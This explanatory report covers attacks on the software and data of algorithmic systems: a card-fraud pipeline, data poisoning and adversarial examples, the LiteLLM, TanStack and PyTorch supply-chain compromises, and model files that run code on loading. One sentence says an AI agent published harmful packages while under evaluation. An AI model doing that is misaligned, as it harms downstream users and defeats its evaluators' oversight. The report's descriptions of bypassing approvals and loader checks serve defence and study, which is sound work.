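# Attacks on the software and data feeds of algorithmic systems

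## What an algorithmic system depends on, and what counts as an attack on it

An algorithm is a finite procedure that turns an input into an output. Some algorithms are rules that a programmer wrote out in full, such as one that declines any payment above a card's limit. Others are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers (weights) that a computer has worked out from data. Both kinds depend on things outside their own logic, including the servers they run on, libraries (collections of routines that other people maintain), and data that comes from somewhere else. An attacker can cause a wrong result by attacking one of these instead of the logic itself.

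Training means working out a model's weights from past examples, and inference means using the finished model on a new case. A feature is a single quantity that the model takes as input, such as the amount of a payment. Many systems also depend on a data feed, a regularly updated stream of outside information, such as prices, positions or temperatures, that the algorithm reads while in use. The pipeline is the chain of programs that collects data, prepares it, trains or runs a model and passes on its output.

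### One card payment from start to finish

Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, profile a model that scores card payments for a European retail bank. They do not name the bank and they call the system representative, so its figures illustrate the scale of such systems rather than document a known installation. The system handles about 4.2 million payments a day, of which about 0.08 per cent are fraudulent, and has 200 milliseconds to score each one. There are several trust boundaries between the card and the decision, which are points where a system accepts code or data that someone else controls.

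The decision starts at a shop's terminal or an online checkout, which supplies the amount, the currency, a code for the type of merchant and the sales channel. The shop, or the firm that supplies its terminal, controls these entries, so they cross a trust boundary before the bank computes anything. Data from the customer's phone or computer crosses another trust boundary. The device supplies a device fingerprint (a set of technical traits that should single out one device) and takes part in the check of the customer's identity, and whoever holds it has some control over both.

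Programs at the bank then collect and store these messages, using code written outside the bank. The survey *Approaches to Fraud Detection on Credit Card Transactions Using Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2020) gives the example of SCARFF, a fraud detector that researchers built from three open-source programs: Kafka, which passes messages between programs; Spark, which spreads a computation over many machines; and Cassandra, a database. A bank that builds its system this way depends on all three projects and on whatever those projects rely on.

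Next, the pipeline computes the features. The model of Mestre and colleagues uses 87. Some are copied directly from the incoming message. Others require history, namely the number and value of the card's payments over the past hour, day and week, compared with what is normal for that customer. A few depend on other people's activity. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) includes the number and value of all payments at the same terminal within 24 hours. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) tests a 14-feature model on synthetic records, and one of its features is the merchant's past fraud rate. One customer's score can therefore change because of what other people did, or what the records show them doing.

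The features go to the model, a file of 250 decision trees, each at most six questions deep. Each tree gives the payment a number based on the answers to questions such as whether the day's spending exceeds a certain figure. The program adds up the 250 numbers and converts the sum into a probability of fraud. The model's weights are the cut-off figures in the questions and the numbers at the ends of the branches. XGBoost, an open-source library, does the arithmetic, which adds another boundary. If the bank rents its server from a cloud company, that adds one more.

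Finally, the system compares the probability with a threshold that staff can set. It automatically blocks a payment above the threshold or sends it to a human analyst, depending on the model's confidence and the amount. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 83 per cent of the frauds in a test set, and 71 per cent of its alarms were correct. If those rates held in daily use, the bank would catch about 2,800 of some 3,400 frauds a day, miss nearly 600 and stop roughly 1,100 legitimate payments. An attacker who got twenty more frauds a day past the system would raise the number missed by less than 4 per cent, an increase that is easy to overlook.

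Some banks give the model less power. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, typically only the terminal's checks and a set of fixed blocking rules run before the bank authorises a payment. The model's score comes slightly later and is used to block the card against further fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a still later stage, in which investigators confirm a suspected fraud before blocking the card, and a false score does less harm where a slower check like this follows it.

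The decision also feeds back into the model. Investigators look into the alarms, and the next version of the model learns from their verdicts, which serve as "fraud" or "genuine" labels. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system with one component that trains only on recent verdicts, to keep up as fraudsters change their habits. The 2019 study of terminal features estimates that verdicts take about a week to arrive. The verdicts also cross a trust boundary, an awkward one because the people who supply them include the bank's own staff.

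### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A thief with a stolen card wants a payment to go through, knows little about the model and can change only his own purchases. A programmer who maintains one of the libraries may want the same thing but can change the code on which every decision runs, so a defence against the thief won't stop the programmer. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) also describes attackers by their objectives, knowledge and capabilities, and adds that they can work together. For example, one attacker can plant harmful training examples that make a model easier for a second attacker to exploit once it is in use. A threat model that considers attackers one at a time will miss this.

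Security engineers usually want code and data to have three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read them, integrity means that no unauthorized person has altered them, and availability means that they are there when needed. The focus here is on integrity and availability, because losing either changes what a system does. Copying a model file breaches confidentiality and may help a thief plan something worse, but copying alone does not change the system's decisions.

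Availability includes responding in time. The bank in the example has 200 milliseconds, so a correct score that arrives after 300 is useless to it. It then needs a fallback, meaning whatever a system does when its normal input or component fails. The two obvious fallbacks are to approve payments unscored or to turn honest customers away, and both are bad. Availability also depends on people, whose capacity is limited. The system in the 2018 study raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day, so every false alarm that an attacker provokes may push a real fraud off the list.

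In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) list this kind of flooding among the aims that intruders now pursue against AI systems, along with slowing a system down and degrading its accuracy. They treat the model as one component of a larger system, with attack surfaces in the model, the data, the software, the run-time environment and the hardware. They also argue that, for an attacker who already has access, ordinary break-ins are often more practical than the mathematical attacks that fill the academic literature. For an outsider with only a payment card, the mathematical attacks may well be more practical.

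### The two routes

An attack on the software changes the computation, while an attack on the data falsifies the input and leaves the computation intact. "Software" here means everything that determines which output follows from a given input: program code, libraries, settings, the model file and the server that runs them.

In principle, investigators can test for a changed computation by running the exact input the system received through a clean copy of the version its owner approved. If the decision differs, someone or something changed the computation. If the decision is the same and still wrong, the likely cause is the data or the model's own mistakes. The test needs a saved copy of the input and of the approved version, and many organisations will have neither. Mestre and colleagues list tamper-evident decision logs among the things that a bank's auditors require, and these logs would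 supply part of what the test needs.

Three points keep the definition exact:

- What counts is the thing the attacker altered, whatever way he got in. A burglar who breaks into a database server to rewrite a customer's payment history has attacked the data.
- In a chain of programs, the first alteration decides. If someone tampers with the collecting program so that it passes false figures to an untouched model, that is an attack on the software, even though the model receives bad data.
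- Training is a computation like any other. In data poisoning, an attacker places harmful examples in the data that a model learns from, and an honest training program then turns them into a bad model. The model is different, but the tampering was with data, so the case belongs to the data route. Someone who edits the weights of a finished model has attacked the software.

### Three neighbours

Adversarial examples, accidents and gaming can all produce the same wrong decision as an attack on a system's software or data feeds, or a decision that appears wrong. Three questions distinguish them from such attacks.

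| Case | Is the computation the approved one? | Would a faultless model answer correctly from this input? | Does someone want a wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the software | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attack on the data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adversarial example | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accident | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | No |
| Gaming | Yes | Yes | No, a better score |

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that exploits an error in what the model has learned. Duddu and colleagues write this as x + δ, where x is the original input and δ is the change, which the attacker computes to make the model's error as large as possible. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known case from 2013, in which faint noise on a photograph of a school bus led a model to label it an ostrich. A person still sees a bus because the picture still contains the information needed to identify it.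 Falsified data is a different problem because it would mislead even a perfect model, for example if a feed reports a temperature of 20 degrees when the true figure is 35. Better training on true examples will not prevent this kind of error.

Gaming means that people actually change their behaviour to get a better score. A customer who switches on a stronger identity check after learning that it makes a block less likely has falsified nothing, because the new score reflects a real change.

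Gaming can be hard to distinguish from an adversarial example. Mestre and colleagues recommend that the bank tell customers what would have reversed a block, and their sample message names a payment below £120 in the customer's home country. If an honest customer follows this advice and makes a smaller purchase, the system correctly allows it. If a thief does the same, the system allows a fraud, even though every detail is recorded truthfully. The two records might be identical, but only the thief has exploited an error in the model.

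### Hard cases

Suppose an employee opens the settings file and raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70. A payment with a score of 0.65, which the system would have blocked the day before, now goes through. This is an attack on the software, even though the threshold is only a number in a file, because the input is true and a rerun with the approved settings gives a different decision. It is an attack even if the employee had a valid login for the file, because permission to open a file doesn't include the right to change the bank's policy. It would not be an attack if the head of the fraud department had approved the new threshold, or if the employee had changed it by accident.

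A seller who pays real customers for praise is a harder case. Integrity holds because nobody has altered a stored record. Authenticity, which means that data comes from its claimed source, also holds because the customers bought the product and wrote the reviews themselves. But the data is no longer accurate, meaning close to the state of the world it should describe, because the shop's ranking algorithm treats each rating as a buyer's free opinion and these ratings were paid for. This is an attack on the data, since the product is no better than before. A seller who earned the same ratings by improving the product would only have responded to the score. A seller who offers a discount for any review, good or bad, falls between these two cases. Each opinion may be sincere while the sample leans towards people who like discounts. Whether that counts as falsification depends on what the operator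 meant the ratings to measure, and an operator who has never written that down cannot settle the question.

If a database fault doubled every record in the card example, each payment's amount, location and device fingerprint would stay correct, but a customer who made three payments totalling €90 today would appear to have made six totalling €180. In the 14-feature model, which also uses the time since the last payment, each copy would seem to come zero seconds after its original. Honest customers would begin to look like thieves making many payments in quick succession. This would be an accident, because nobody intended it. An attacker could produce much the same records by sending each message twice, which would be an attack on the data, or by planting the fault in the database program, which would be an attack on the software.

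The records alone may not show which of these happened, but the difference affects the response because an attacker, unlike a fault, can adapt to a repair. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, may draw a similar distinction in its planned guidance on AI incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

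### How NIST sorts attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), numbered AI 100-2 E2025, sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks. NIST planned to update it yearly, but the catalogue entry shows no later edition, only a June 2025 note about an error in the index of attacks. The taxonomy first separates predictive systems, such as the fraud model, from generative ones, which produce text or images. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, control and knowledge. Attackers of predictive systems aim to break availability, integrity or privacy; for generative systems the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions. Attackers may control the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs in use, or they may be able to query the model. Their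 knowledge ranges from "white-box" (everything) to "black-box" (little or nothing). NIST's "integrity violation" is broader than the loss of integrity defined above because it covers any deliberate interference that makes a system produce what the attacker wants. An adversarial example therefore counts even if nobody has altered a stored file. The taxonomy excludes failures without an adversary and much of the software route, since it leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

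## Malicious code in the libraries and release process

The bank in the card-payment example runs XGBoost, Kafka and much other code written outside the bank. This code, together with the tools and accounts its makers use to build and deliver it, makes up the bank's software supply chain. An attacker who alters a single release in this chain can get his own code onto machines that he has never broken into and whose owners he may not know.

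### How a library reaches a running system

Programmers distribute a library as a package, a file with a name and a version number, which they upload to a public registry. The main registry is PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. To use a library, a programmer gives its name to an installer, a program that downloads the package and puts its code where other programs can find it. Most packages depend on other packages, so the installer downloads those too, then the packages they depend on, and so on. The full list can include hundreds of packages.

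Suppose a hospital installs a program that summarises doctors' letters. The program uses a toolkit for building AI agents, and the toolkit requires LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, without specifying a version. The installer then downloads the newest version of LiteLLM on PyPI, which may be ten minutes old. If an attacker published that version, the attacker's code is now on the hospital's server, although nobody there chose LiteLLM and perhaps nobody has heard of it.

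Many companies have a build server that downloads the libraries, tests the company's program and prepares a new release whenever a programmer changes a line, often with nobody watching. Programmers call this continuous integration, or CI. A build server that also publishes releases needs credentials to do so, which makes it a target for attackers who want to steal them.

A registry accepts a new version of a package from anyone who presents the right token, a long string of characters that programs use as a password. PyPI does not require the package to match the source code that the maintainers publish on GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. An attacker with a stolen token can therefore publish a release under somebody else's name, and anyone who reads only the public source code will see nothing wrong.

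A library's code runs with the same permissions as the program that uses it. Model files can also carry code, but an attacker needs a trick to make it run, whereas programs run library code as part of normal use. An altered copy of the XGBoost library could give a low fraud score to every payment at one shop. The attackers in the cases below tried to steal passwords and keys instead, but code that can read a program's keys can usually also change its outputs.

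In an early case, an attacker got malicious code to users of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, without stealing a password or altering PyTorch itself. In December 2022 PyTorch's nightly builds (test versions released every day) depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own registry. The attacker uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. The installer gave PyPI's copy priority, so people who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's package, which collected files such as login keys and sent them elsewhere. PyTorch's maintainers renamed their package and reserved the new name on PyPI.

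### March 2026: the security scanner

LiteLLM lets programs call models from many companies through one interface, so it usually holds the keys to its user's accounts with all those companies. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) puts its downloads at over 95 million a month.

The March attack began at another company, Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, a program that searches software for known weaknesses. After an earlier break-in, Aqua replaced its credentials over a few days rather than all at once. Aqua said the intruder could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials as Aqua created them (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, 2026). On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used its access to compromise Trivy.

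LiteLLM's build server ran Trivy as a safety check. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the script always installed the newest Trivy without checking the file against a known fingerprint. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two further causes: all build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and other registries. Trivy did not need these credentials but could read them, so the attackers' code inside Trivy could read them too.

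On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 straight to PyPI, followed 13 minutes later by version 1.82.8. Hopper (2026), in *LiteLLM Got Owned, and Your Dependencies Might Be Next*, pointed out the same day that GitHub showed no matching release. In 1.82.7 the harmful code was in LiteLLM's server component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes every time it starts, so the code ran even if LiteLLM was installed but never used. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords, and sent what they found to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

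Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, warned others about the LiteLLM release after it severely disrupted his computer. FutureSearch (2026) reported that the owner's account closed the public GitHub discussion of the problem as "not planned", while hundreds of bots flooded it with messages. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the LiteLLM author's accounts as well.

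LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious code was available to download for about 40 minutes, but Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts it at about three hours. Snyk's figure of 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads a day implies that people and build servers would download about 94,000 copies in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours, though many of those would be older versions. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports the best evidence of the damage. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 company domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. A company's name in the archive does not show how much of its systems the attackers reached.

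The malicious release did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a package that contains the program and everything it needs to run. LiteLLM built the image from a list of exact versions, so the image did not include the new release. However, LiteLLM did not specify an exact version for the scanner that checked the software it shipped.

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the changes, including a private repository for releases, signed Docker images, and a rule that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. Seven months after the first attack, an intruder published malware through the new process.

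LiteLLM's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), traces the attack to 27 May, when a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents went into a public LiteLLM repository. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and marked the key for revocation, but they never revoked it, so the service kept accepting it. Overwriting the file hid the key from later visitors, but anyone who had already copied it could still use it 136 days later.

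On 10 October the intruder used the key to enter the platform. The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and LiteLLM had given them one from the account of its GitHub organisation's owner, with the owner's full powers. GitHub issues this kind of token after a two-step login and does not ask for the second step again before sensitive changes. With the owner's token, the intruder started jobs on LiteLLM's build system that sent out two engineers' tokens. The jobs took about a minute, and the intruder deleted the records minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

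On 21 October the intruder tried to make the release program take its source code from a lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm, instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm. This change needed an approval that the intruder could not get, so the intruder used the owner's token to switch the restriction off. LiteLLM's release system then built version 1.107.0 from the wrong source, signed it and published it. The accounts of Jensen and Wang and The Hacker News give this timeline:

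| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The intruder overrides the restrictions and changes the release program |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The Docker images appear |
| 11:53 | The intruder starts deleting the records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
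| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines it |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |

The package was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. The Docker images stayed up longer because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

Like the malicious code in version 1.82.8 in March, the code in this release ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. One part stole credentials, and another checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of further code to download and run, so the attacker could have changed what infected machines did long after the theft. According to Help Net Security, the file was empty when researchers at the security firm Socket looked at it that day.

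*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports an estimate by Wiz, a cloud security company, of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious code. LiteLLM normally has about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 every 104 minutes at an even rate. If both figures are right, about four in five downloads were of other versions, presumably because those users had set their systems to install an older one. The number of victims may also be lower than the number of downloads, since one build server may fetch the same package many times a day. Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within hours to find out which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

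Early reports traced the stolen tokens to log files on an exposed LiteLLM server. Jensen and Wang replaced that explanation two days after the attack, and this section follows their version. It is the victim's own account of its mistakes, though an unflattering one.

### What a valid signature proves

A digital signature is a number computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. A provenance attestation adds a signed record of where and by which process the package was built, for example from which repository and by which job on the build server. The case for trusting a release that has one goes like this:

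1. The signature is valid, so the file comes unaltered from the build process that it names.
2. That build process ran only code that the maintainers had approved.
3. The approved code is harmless.
4. Therefore the release is safe to install.

The software that checks signatures tests only the first premise. An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building websites, shows that this premise can be true while the second is false. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, according to Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code*. The malicious versions had valid attestations. *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) reports that the attacker stole no npm tokens and did not compromise the publishing workflow itself.

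The attacker combined three known weaknesses, listed in Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project, and TanStack's build server processed such proposals automatically. A wrong setting let a stranger's code run there with some of the project's own rights. The attacker's code tampered with the server's cache, which stores files to save time. The genuine release job later used the same cache, so it ran the attacker's code. That code read a temporary identity token from the job's memory and used it to publish the packages.

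Because the token was genuine, npm accepted the packages as TanStack's own. A careful user who read the attestations would probably have found nothing wrong, since they pointed to the right project. A signature on the finished file could not show that the release job had also run a stranger's code.

LiteLLM's October release also had a valid signature and failed on the second premise, but in this case users could have caught the problem. Help Net Security reports that the build records for the Docker image listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source. A user who compared that with the correct name would have noticed the extra hyphen and rejected the image, even though its signature was valid. The March releases went to PyPI without passing through LiteLLM's build process, so they could not have had a genuine attestation from it. Even then, attestations would have protected only users whose installers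 refused packages without them.

The third premise can fail even without an attacker. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared its recent packages with their source code and declared version 1.82.6 clean, meaning that nobody had tampered with it. LiteLLM later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6, had an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys. Such a flaw lets an outsider hide database commands in input.

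### From TanStack to Mistral

The TanStack attack was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which used a worm, a program that spreads without a person directing each step. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that Socket dates the campaign from 29 April and suspects TeamPCP. Such a worm steals credentials from a programmer's computer. If those credentials allow publishing packages, the worm can release infected versions of the programmer's packages, which then infect other programmers. Socket advised victims to replace their npm tokens first and their cloud credentials later, which makes sense if stopping the spread is most urgent.

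The attack reached companies including Mistral, which makes language models. Mistral (2026) traced the incident to an affected developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. About three hours after the TanStack releases, nine infected versions of three Mistral packages appeared on npm. An infected version of its Python library, 2.4.6, appeared on PyPI soon after midnight UTC. The npm and PyPI releases each stayed up for about three hours. The npm versions were harmless in practice because they called a file that did not exist. The Python version worked on Linux, where it started collecting credentials as soon as a program loaded the library.

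A company that had never used TanStack, or even JavaScript, could therefore lose its passwords by installing Mistral's Python library. LiteLLM was not affected this time because it calls Mistral's models directly over the web and never loads Mistral's library. LiteLLM reports that the same campaign included more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. AI agents can also publish harmful packages, as one did in 2026 while under evaluation.

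### Two approvals from one intruder

Many projects require two people to agree to a release, so that one careless or dishonest engineer cannot publish alone. This works only if a different person controls each account. At LiteLLM, an engineer normally started a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, approved it. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, because it wanted to send out fixes more often. The intruder started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. GitHub recorded an approval from a second engineer, although neither engineer had done anything.

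Jensen and Wang doubt that the stricter rule would have stopped the attack, since an intruder with the owner's token could have removed the rule. They think the intruder used separate accounts only to leave less conspicuous records. This is plausible, because the intruder had already used the owner's token that morning to get round the approval rule on the release program. But switching off a second rule would have left another trace. The intruder changed the release program between 30 and 90 minutes before the malware appeared on PyPI, so LiteLLM might have stopped the release if it had received an alert about those changes and acted at once.

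Two-person approval still protects against one dishonest engineer, or one stolen token unless it is the owner's. It protects against an intruder with several tokens only if each approval depends on something that nobody can copy from a server, such as a physical security key that the approver must touch. Changing the rule should need the same approval. Otherwise the owner, or anyone who has stolen the owner's token, can remove the rule and then publish alone.

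### What each defence stops and misses

#### Fixed versions with hashes

Pinning means listing the exact version of every package that a program may use. A stronger form also lists a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, and with modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The installer rejects any file whose hash differs from the listed one, even if its name and version number are right.

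Pinning stops new releases from being installed automatically, and the hash guards against someone swapping the file behind an old version number. Pinning by hash also helps with Docker images. During the October attack, the label "latest" pointed to the malicious image, so anyone who downloaded "latest" got the malware, while anyone who requested an older image by its hash still got the clean file.

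But a hash shows only that a file is the one on the list. A programmer who updated the list during those 104 minutes in October would have recorded the malicious version along with its correct hash. If the list omits indirect dependencies or the tools that run during the build, it also leaves the kind of gap that let the Trivy attack reach LiteLLM. Pinning a version also means missing later fixes. In March, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to wait for a later verified release. Users who stayed on 1.82.6 kept the database flaw.

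#### A delay before new releases

After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to have LiteLLM wait before adopting new versions of other people's packages. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* also argues for waiting. A one-day wait would have kept out both sets of malicious LiteLLM releases and the infected Mistral packages. Keeping out the false PyTorch dependency, which was available for about five days, would have required a wait of nearly a week.

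The delay works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. McMahon found the March release because he had installed it. If everyone waited a day, discovery would depend on researchers and firms that inspect packages without using them. That may be enough, since Machluf reported the October release 27 minutes after it appeared. An attacker could still write code that does nothing suspicious until the waiting period ends.

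Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, warn that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. LiteLLM plans to give organisations the most serious fixes through a private registry before it makes them public. Users without access to such a registry have to either risk installing a bad new release or keep running software with a known flaw. Exempting urgent security fixes from the wait would help, though an attacker could then describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

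#### Short-lived and narrow credentials

A short-lived credential expires within minutes or hours, and a narrow one permits only a particular task. The PyPI credentials that LiteLLM lost in March were long-lived, and every step of the build could read them. LiteLLM then switched to trusted publishing, in which PyPI issues a temporary credential to one approved release job, so a thief who copies the credential has little time to use it.

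The TanStack attacker needed only a little time with the temporary token, because the attacker's code was already inside the job when the token arrived. In October the intruder did not need to steal a PyPI credential, because the owner's GitHub token gave control of the job that received one. The main failure was that this GitHub token allowed more than LiteLLM's agents needed. They needed only to propose changes, and a token limited to that would not have let the intruder switch off the restrictions on the release program.

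In November, LiteLLM also stopped using a stored key to sign its releases, so there is no longer a permanent key to steal. An intruder who controls the release job would still get a valid signature.

Expiry dates also limit the harm when people forget to revoke a credential. The master key that leaked in May would have been useless in October if it had expired after 90 days. People also need to revoke credentials all at once, because an intruder with one working token may be able to steal the replacements, as may have happened at Aqua. In October LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every token for every internal system, including systems it had no evidence the intruder had reached.

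#### Alerts on one's own releases

Maintainers can set up an alert for new versions of their package and check whether each release was planned. TanStack had no such alert and learned of its compromise from outsiders, according to devtake. LiteLLM learned of the October release about 80 minutes after it appeared on PyPI and nearly an hour after Machluf's report.

An alert cannot stop the first downloads, but it can reduce the total. PyPI quarantined the October release within about 25 minutes of LiteLLM learning about it. If an alert had gone out immediately and the response had been equally quick, the package would have been available for about 25 minutes instead of 104. At a constant download rate, that would have meant roughly 12,000 downloads instead of 49,000.

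An alert helps only if somebody is awake to read it and has permission to remove the package. TanStack could not remove all its infected versions at once because npm restricts the deletion of packages that others depend on, so some infected versions remained available for hours. The alert also has to come from a service that the intruder does not control. In October the intruder began deleting records of the release 14 minutes after the package reached PyPI. An alert that relied on those records, or on the owner's GitHub account, might have disappeared with them.

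## Model files that run code or carry altered behaviour

Organisations often download a finished model instead of training one, usually from a hub, a website where people share models. A malicious model file can attack the computer that loads it, for example by stealing the passwords stored there, and this works even if the file contains no model at all. Alternatively, the file can load normally but contain a model that makes wrong decisions. For example, a thief who wants a bank to accept his stolen cards could supply a model that passes its tests but gives his own purchases a low fraud score. Antivirus software may catch hostile code in the file, but it cannot check whether a model's weights are the right ones.

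### Why loading a file can run code

While a program runs, it keeps a model in memory as a set of connected objects. Serialization means saving those objects to a file so that another program can rebuild them later. Python's built-in format for this is pickle, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. These instructions can make Python look up a function by name and call it with certain values, since some objects can't be rebuilt any other way. Python does not check whether the function is related to the model, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands. Python will then call it while loading the file, before the model is used.

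*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a case from March in which a repository (a folder of files for one model) on the hub Hugging Face was falsely presented as the language model Qwen2. It contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. The file had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. A real language model takes up at least hundreds of megabytes, so the file's size alone should have made people suspicious.

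The safest files hold only weights. The user's program must already contain the model's structure, such as its layers and the connections between them, and it reads only numbers from the file. Many people prefer a file that rebuilds the whole model with one command, but the loader then has to follow more instructions from the file.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the formats of five widely used frameworks, which are libraries for building models: TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. The main options differ in what limits the code that a file can run:

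| Format | What the file holds | What limits the code it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding the whole model | Nothing |
| PyTorch, weights only | Weights, stored as a pickle | The loader accepts only arrays of numbers and a few basic types |
| Keras, with "safe mode" on | A text description of the whole model, plus weights | The loader's checks on what the description may refer to |
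| Skops, for scikit-learn | A text description of the whole model, plus weights | A list of trusted types; the user must approve any others |
| ONNX | Weights and a chart of the calculation | A fixed list of mathematical operations |
| XGBoost's own format | The decision trees | The library already contains the structure |

A user who loads a weights-only file still has to trust the source of the code for the model's structure. Copying that code from the same stranger who supplied the weights makes the user little safer. The bank's fraud model carries less risk because XGBoost supplies the structure and its own format contains no executable code. But that format leaves out some of the settings needed to resume training, and XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle for people who want to keep them. The bank could therefore use the safe format every day and still open a pickle file when it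 updates the model.

### Is a file made of data safe?

Keras and Skops both store a whole model without pickle, describing it in JSON, a text format for lists and named values. The argument that this is safe depends on the file holding only data and the loader never turning data into function calls. If both are true, whoever writes the file can choose the model's layers and numbers but cannot make the computer do anything else.

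Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano examined the source code of Keras and Skops by hand and found six previously unknown flaws. Each let a model file run code of an attacker's choice. In four of the six, the file contained only data, but the loader turned that data into function calls.

One of these flaws was in the way Keras creates layers. A Keras file names the Python code that creates each layer. If the name belonged to a function, Keras used that function without checking that it had anything to do with layers. A file could therefore list Python's standard function for starting other programs as a "layer". Keras's developers responded by restricting the names to a short list of trusted modules, most of them part of Keras. The researchers then bypassed the restriction using only functions inside Keras, including one that switched safe mode off.

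The other two were in Skops, which shows the user any unfamiliar types in a file and asks for approval. In both, Skops checked one part of a function's name and used another. A user could approve a harmless type, such as a whole number, while the loader fetched a function that ran the attacker's code. The list did not show the dangerous part, so reading it carefully would not have helped.

In the remaining two flaws, the file contained more than data. Keras still opens an older format that can contain code, and when a user loaded such a file with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting without a warning. Skops's feature for writing a model's documentation also loaded the model, and if the file was not in Skops's own format, the feature silently passed it to a loader based on pickle.

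The researchers reported the problem with the older Keras format to Google's security team, which handles such reports for Keras. Google declined to fix it, saying it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", but added that it did not speak for the Keras team, who might disagree. The Keras team did extend safe mode to the older format, in version 3.11.3. The Skops developers also fixed all three flaws in their software. These fixes help only people who install them, and Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones.

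Google's team also told the researchers that "models are code". That is a good rule for any format that can rebuild almost any Python object, because the loader's developers must anticipate every harmful use of every function it can reach. It is less true of a format with a short, fixed list of operations, though its safety still depends on which operations are listed. Digregorio and colleagues cite an attack called TensorAbuse, which used TensorFlow's legitimate operations to read files and send messages over the network while a model ran.

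### What Hugging Face's scanners found

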